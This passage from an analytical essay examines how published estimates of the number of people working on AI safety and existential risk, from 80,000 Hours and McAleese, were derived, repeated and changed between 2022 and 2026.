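A commenter on LessWrong objected to how 80,000 Hours presented the number, regardless of its accuracy. The commenter argued that stressing how few people work "directly" on existential risk could encourage an us-versus-them attitude and make other researchers feel that they don't count, just as more of them were becoming concerned about powerful AI. The commenter also said that the people counted don't know which work reduces the risk most, and that many who weren't counted do technically indistinguishable work. The commenter wanted the field to work out which research helps most and build wider agreement about it.

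The comment gives no evidence that the figure discouraged anyone, and a small number might attract some researchers by showing that they are needed. The point about indistinguishable work is harder to answer, because if two people do the same research and make the same progress, but only one does it because of existential risk, the count could include that person and leave out the other. Hilton accepted that outsiders do relevant work, but the short version of the argument, which cites 300 or 400 people, doesn't mention this.

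### Why only 300 after a decade?

Besides the strict counting rules and the small size of the effective altruism movement, Hilton gave three reasons why the movement's years of promoting AI safety had produced so few workers. First, AI safety had been even more neglected in the past, so effective altruists had founded most of its organisations, and the field could hardly outgrow the movement. Second, the focus on existential risk excluded more people than it would in biology, where much ordinary pandemic policy also helps against the worst pandemics. Third, the field had barely existed ten years earlier and had very few senior people to train newcomers.

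The history supports the argument that the field is neglected, because it suggests that the field was small for reasons other than a lack of useful work. The shortage of mentors weakens the argument. If a newcomer needs supervision and only a few people can provide it, 1/N overstates what the next junior recruit will add and understates the value of someone who can supervise. Leech had suggested that academia could help because it has many more senior researchers, but Buck doubted that most of them had useful ideas about long-term safety.

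### How the figure changed as others repeated it

One summary of the profile on the Effective Altruism Forum dropped the estimate's qualifications and described the 400 people as about 400 researchers working on AI alignment. Hilton estimated that about 100 of them worked on governance, strategy or advocacy, so the summary overstated the technical workforce by a third.

The title of another forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, leaves out both "directly" and "existential". This makes the field sound smaller than it is, because Hilton deliberately excluded work on other harms from AI. McAleese replied in the thread with the total from their own 2022 count, which was also about 400. McAleese's table was one of Hilton's three inputs, so the two figures don't independently confirm each other.

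The number 300 is even easier to confuse, because it was both Hilton's August total for all direct work and McAleese's rounded figure for technical researchers alone. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay urging more work on the problem, uses it for technical researchers. The essay compares 300 full-time safety researchers with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, a ratio of about 300 to 1. It describes the larger group as capabilities researchers, though that group includes everyone in the field, whatever they work on. The 300 includes only full-time specialists, so if 1% of the 100,000 were doing useful safety work, that would be another 1,000 people, more than three times the number of specialists.

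## From 400 to "a few thousand": the figures of 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, when the figure of 400 was more than a year old, Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had redone the calculation now that so many AI safety organisations had sprung up. McAleese had no new count, but replied in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* with an estimate of about 580 people. This applied the 28% yearly growth from the 2022 model to McAleese's own 2022 total of about 400 over a year and a half. McAleese suspected that academia had grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number could be much higher.

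80,000 Hours seems to have kept its estimate of 400 until it replaced the whole 2022 profile in 2025. By then the estimate was at least two years old, and McAleese had modelled the field as growing by more than 25% a year.

### The 2025 profile

The 2022 article covered existential risk from AI in general and treated power-seeking AI as the main concern, as Qureshi (2025) explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. Its replacement, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, covers only the danger that AI systems seek power for their own ends and disempower humanity.

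In its passage on neglect, 80,000 Hours says it estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It then cites a 2025 analysis with a total of 1,100, which it says may be an undercount because the analysis only includes organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Its current estimate is "a few thousand people working on major AI risks", not all of whom focus on power-seeking.

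The December 2022 revision to 400 no longer appears, although Hilton had presented it as the better estimate. Leaving it out makes the growth look larger, since 1,100 is 3.7 times 300 but only 2.75 times 400.

The 1,100 figure was also probably added to the profile after it was first published. On 28 October 2025 Qureshi said the article had come out "earlier this year", but McAleese had published the count only a month before, on 27 September.

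### McAleese's count of 2025

The analysis is McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which updates the 2022 count. It estimates about 600 FTE in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work. McAleese published two versions of the data, one with 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTE and the other with 604 and 500. Both total about 1,100.

McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, to find organisations. McAleese then checked the team page on each organisation's website, its LinkedIn and its published work, and guessed its number of FTE, a method McAleese described as intuitive. For the big AI companies, McAleese based the guess on their research agendas and output. Large technical entries include the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30). The largest non-technical entries are the European AI Office (50) and the Centre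 for the Governance of AI (40).

One of the other large technical entries is a duplicate. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons and fellowships, is listed once with 10 FTE and once with 40. When a reader asked about this, McAleese said it was unintentional and promised to remove the duplicate. Deleting either row from the version with 620 leaves 580 or 610, so "about 600" is still accurate.

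Most critics thought the count was too low. Ben, the academic who objected that it misses safety researchers outside safety organisations, also suggested looking through Chinese research institutes and the "Responsible AI" initiatives at American universities. The tables include only a few Chinese groups, such as Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people. Another reader thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese hadn't heard of the ones this reader named and agreed to add them.

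Readers also found the company figures low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that the count covers teams working full-time on safety, which had been growing fast, and could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

The main argument that the total was too high came from Sean, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. McAleese had given the centre 25 FTE, but its work ranges across AI ethics and the humanities, and Sean thought maybe a quarter of it was relevant to governing the most powerful AI. McAleese accepted that the figure might be too high. Sean expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 FTE in the table. Counting a quarter of each would remove 30 people from the total. Critics who thought the total was too low wanted to add many more than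 that, so 1,100 is more likely too low than too high for safety work of all kinds. It could still be too high under Hilton's rules, which would leave out regulators and ethicists who mainly target other harms.

### How fast did the field grow?

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data and estimated that FTE grew by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%. The FTE growth rate is probably too low, because the model gives every organisation its 2025 staff in every year since its founding. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. A reader named Daniel, who had been around the field in 2015, thought the model's figure of about 50 FTE for that year should be 30 at most, and McAleese agreed.

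The same problem affects 2022. Adding up the technical groups in the table that existed by the end of that year gives about 400 FTE, whereas McAleese counted 277 at the time. A curve based on the table therefore starts too high and understates the growth since then.

Comparing McAleese's two counts directly avoids this, and they are the closest thing available to a like-for-like comparison:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Ratio | Implied yearly growth |
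|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 604 | 2.2 | 30% |
| Non-technical | 86 | 500 | 5.8 | 80% |
| Total | 363 | 1,104 | 3.0 | 45% |

One reader of the 2025 count pointed out that technical safety research, at 21% a year, was growing more slowly than research on AI capabilities. The reader estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, based on company headcounts and numbers of papers. If technical safety research were growing at 30%, it would be roughly keeping pace.

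The two counts also don't cover quite the same people. In 2022 McAleese included 80 technical people outside the listed organisations. The 2025 table lists only a couple of researchers individually and has no such row, though McAleese considered adding one. Without the 80, the 2022 figure is 197, so the staff of technical organisations tripled in three years.

Some of that increase must come from a more thorough search. One commenter noted that McAleese's revisions to past years always went up. In 2022 McAleese estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, but the 2025 data show more than 100. The commenter argued that McAleese keeps finding people who had already worked on safety for years, so the 2025 count would also be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese agreed that the new data covered more organisations, but pointed out that the change in the model also raised the early figures.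 That change has nothing to do with missing people, so the commenter's correction is probably too large.

But a lot of the growth is real. About 240 of the technical FTE in 2025 were at groups founded in 2023 or later, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the AI Security Institute. These groups could not have been in the 2022 count, though some of their staff will have moved from older ones.

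The non-technical increase is harder to trust. McAleese cut the Leverhulme Centre from 10 people to 4 in 2022 after readers objected, then gave it 25 in 2025. If Sean's estimate of a quarter is right, the 2025 number should have been about 6, so nearly all of the Centre's apparent growth came from a looser definition. But 195 of the non-technical FTE were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Even without the European AI Office, whose staff also do a lot of work unrelated to existential risk, 145 remain, which is more than McAleese's non-technical total for 2022.

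### Why the published figures are not a series

It is tempting to read 300, 400, 1,100 and "a few thousand" as the growth of one field. Each number answers a different question, though:

| Figure | Date | Estimator | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | August 2022 | Hilton | direct work on existential risk, from AI Watch |
| 400 | December 2022 | Hilton | the same work, from three sources |
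| 1,100 | September 2025 | McAleese | FTE at organisations McAleese classed as working on AI safety |
| A few thousand | 2025 | 80,000 Hours | people working on major AI risks, at any organisation |

The change from 300 to 400 came from a better estimate of nearly the same number of people. Between the estimates of 400 and 1,100, the field grew, but the estimator and the rules for whom to count also changed. Hilton tried to exclude people whose work reduces existential risk only indirectly. McAleese guessed what share of each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety. The technical list includes work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which is relevant to everyday misuse as well as to catastrophes.

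The change from 1,100 to "a few thousand" does not reflect growth, because 80,000 Hours offers the second figure as a correction to the first for the same period. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, plotting the four figures would show the field growing tenfold in three years, but McAleese's two counts support about a threefold increase.

### Is "a few thousand" plausible?

80,000 Hours doesn't show how it got from 1,100 to a few thousand. If the true number is 3,000, McAleese's count missed nearly two thirds of the people. Increasing the whole total by the commenter's 50 to 100% gives only 1,650 to 2,200.

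AI companies could account for some of the rest. McAleese's tables list about 110 FTE of technical and governance staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* and wrote that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner seats about 250 to 400 people, which suggests two to four times as many as McAleese found. The comparison is loose because Olson was also concerned with errors and effects on mental health, and safety work on those wouldn't count as direct work on existential risk.

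Trainees could make up an even larger part of the gap. By one forecast, AI safety research fellowships will have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone. Hilton's rules exclude people who are still building their skills, but a looser estimate of people "working on" AI risk might include many of them.

The wider range of risks is probably the main reason for the higher figure. Someone working to prevent AI-designed bioweapons or AI-assisted coups deals with a major AI risk, but may work at a biosecurity or defence organisation that McAleese had no reason to list. So "a few thousand" is plausible for major AI risks in general. The number working on power-seeking AI, the profile's subject, must be smaller, and 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate it. Under the 1/N rule, the next recruit is worth three times as much in a field of 1,000 as in a field of 3,000.

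### The Nature Conservancy comparison

To show that a few thousand is still a small number, 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, alone has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The range comes from two databases, Cause IQ, which lists 4,459 employees, and Zippia, which lists 3,000. As a check, 80,000 Hours cites the charity's own statement that it employs over 1,000 scientists.

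The comparison counts all of the charity's employees, including fundraisers, accountants and office managers, but 80,000 Hours had left such jobs out of its 2022 headcount for AI. It would be fairer to compare the charity's scientists, who number over 1,000, with McAleese's count of about 600 technical researchers. If both figures are right, the charity has less than twice as many scientists as there are technical AI safety researchers, which is still striking but less dramatic than the original comparison.

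*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from February 2026, repeats the comparison and adds that the World Health Organization (WHO) employs over 8,000 people. The WHO comparison has the same flaw. A reader of McAleese's count made a broader comparison, citing 690,900 full-time green jobs in the UK and 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide. Those figures include people who install solar panels, and the nearest equivalent in AI might be everyone employed to make AI products safe and reliable enough to sell.

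The broader claim, that far more people work on the environment than on AI risk, is almost certainly true, because the Nature Conservancy is only one of many environmental organisations. But a good comparison would count people in both fields in the same way, and 80,000 Hours hasn't published such a comparison.

### The figures of 2026

80,000 Hours gave two different totals in 2026. In the February article, it estimated that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, which include people using AI to seize power over others as well as loss of control to AI. The article also describes McAleese's 1,100 as people working on existential risks from AI, a stricter description than McAleese's data supports.

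80,000 Hours says in its career guide that "probably around 1,000" people research AI alignment and control (control means safeguards that limit the damage if an AI system turns out to have the wrong goals). The number for AI-enabled concentration of power is only in the tens. These figures can be consistent with a few thousand people working on all the main risks only if many of them work on other risks or in roles other than research.

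The source for the 1,000 is again McAleese's count, and the note beside it describes all 1,100 people as researchers. But 500 of them are non-technical FTEs, including campaigners at Pause AI and officials at the European AI Office. If alignment and control research means technical work, McAleese's data supports about 600. The true number may well be 1,000 once academics and uncounted company staff are included, but the cited source doesn't show that.

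Spending gives a rough check on the headcount. The same guide puts yearly investment in alignment and control at $1 billion, as an upper estimate. Spread over 1,000 people, that is $1 million each, compared with about $90,000 in 2017. Higher pay for AI researchers and spending on computing power explain part of the increase, but the funding figure still looks too high, the headcount too low, or both. On 80,000 Hours' old neglectedness scale, $1 billion would score 4 points and 1,000 people would score 6, so spending would again determine the score.

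Todd wrote in a comment on his newsletter that 80,000 Hours had commissioned more recent estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), but that they "haven't been published". He was "pretty confident", from knowing the organisations in the field, that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands.

The comment has no date. It can't be later than 19 April 2026, when an archive stored the page, and it may be a year older, because another exchange under the same post links to a March 2025 message on X and mentions a "recent" podcast episode. If Todd wrote it in spring 2025, his "thousands" can't be a reaction to McAleese's count, which came later, and 80,000 Hours already had unpublished estimates when it cited the 1,100 in its profile.
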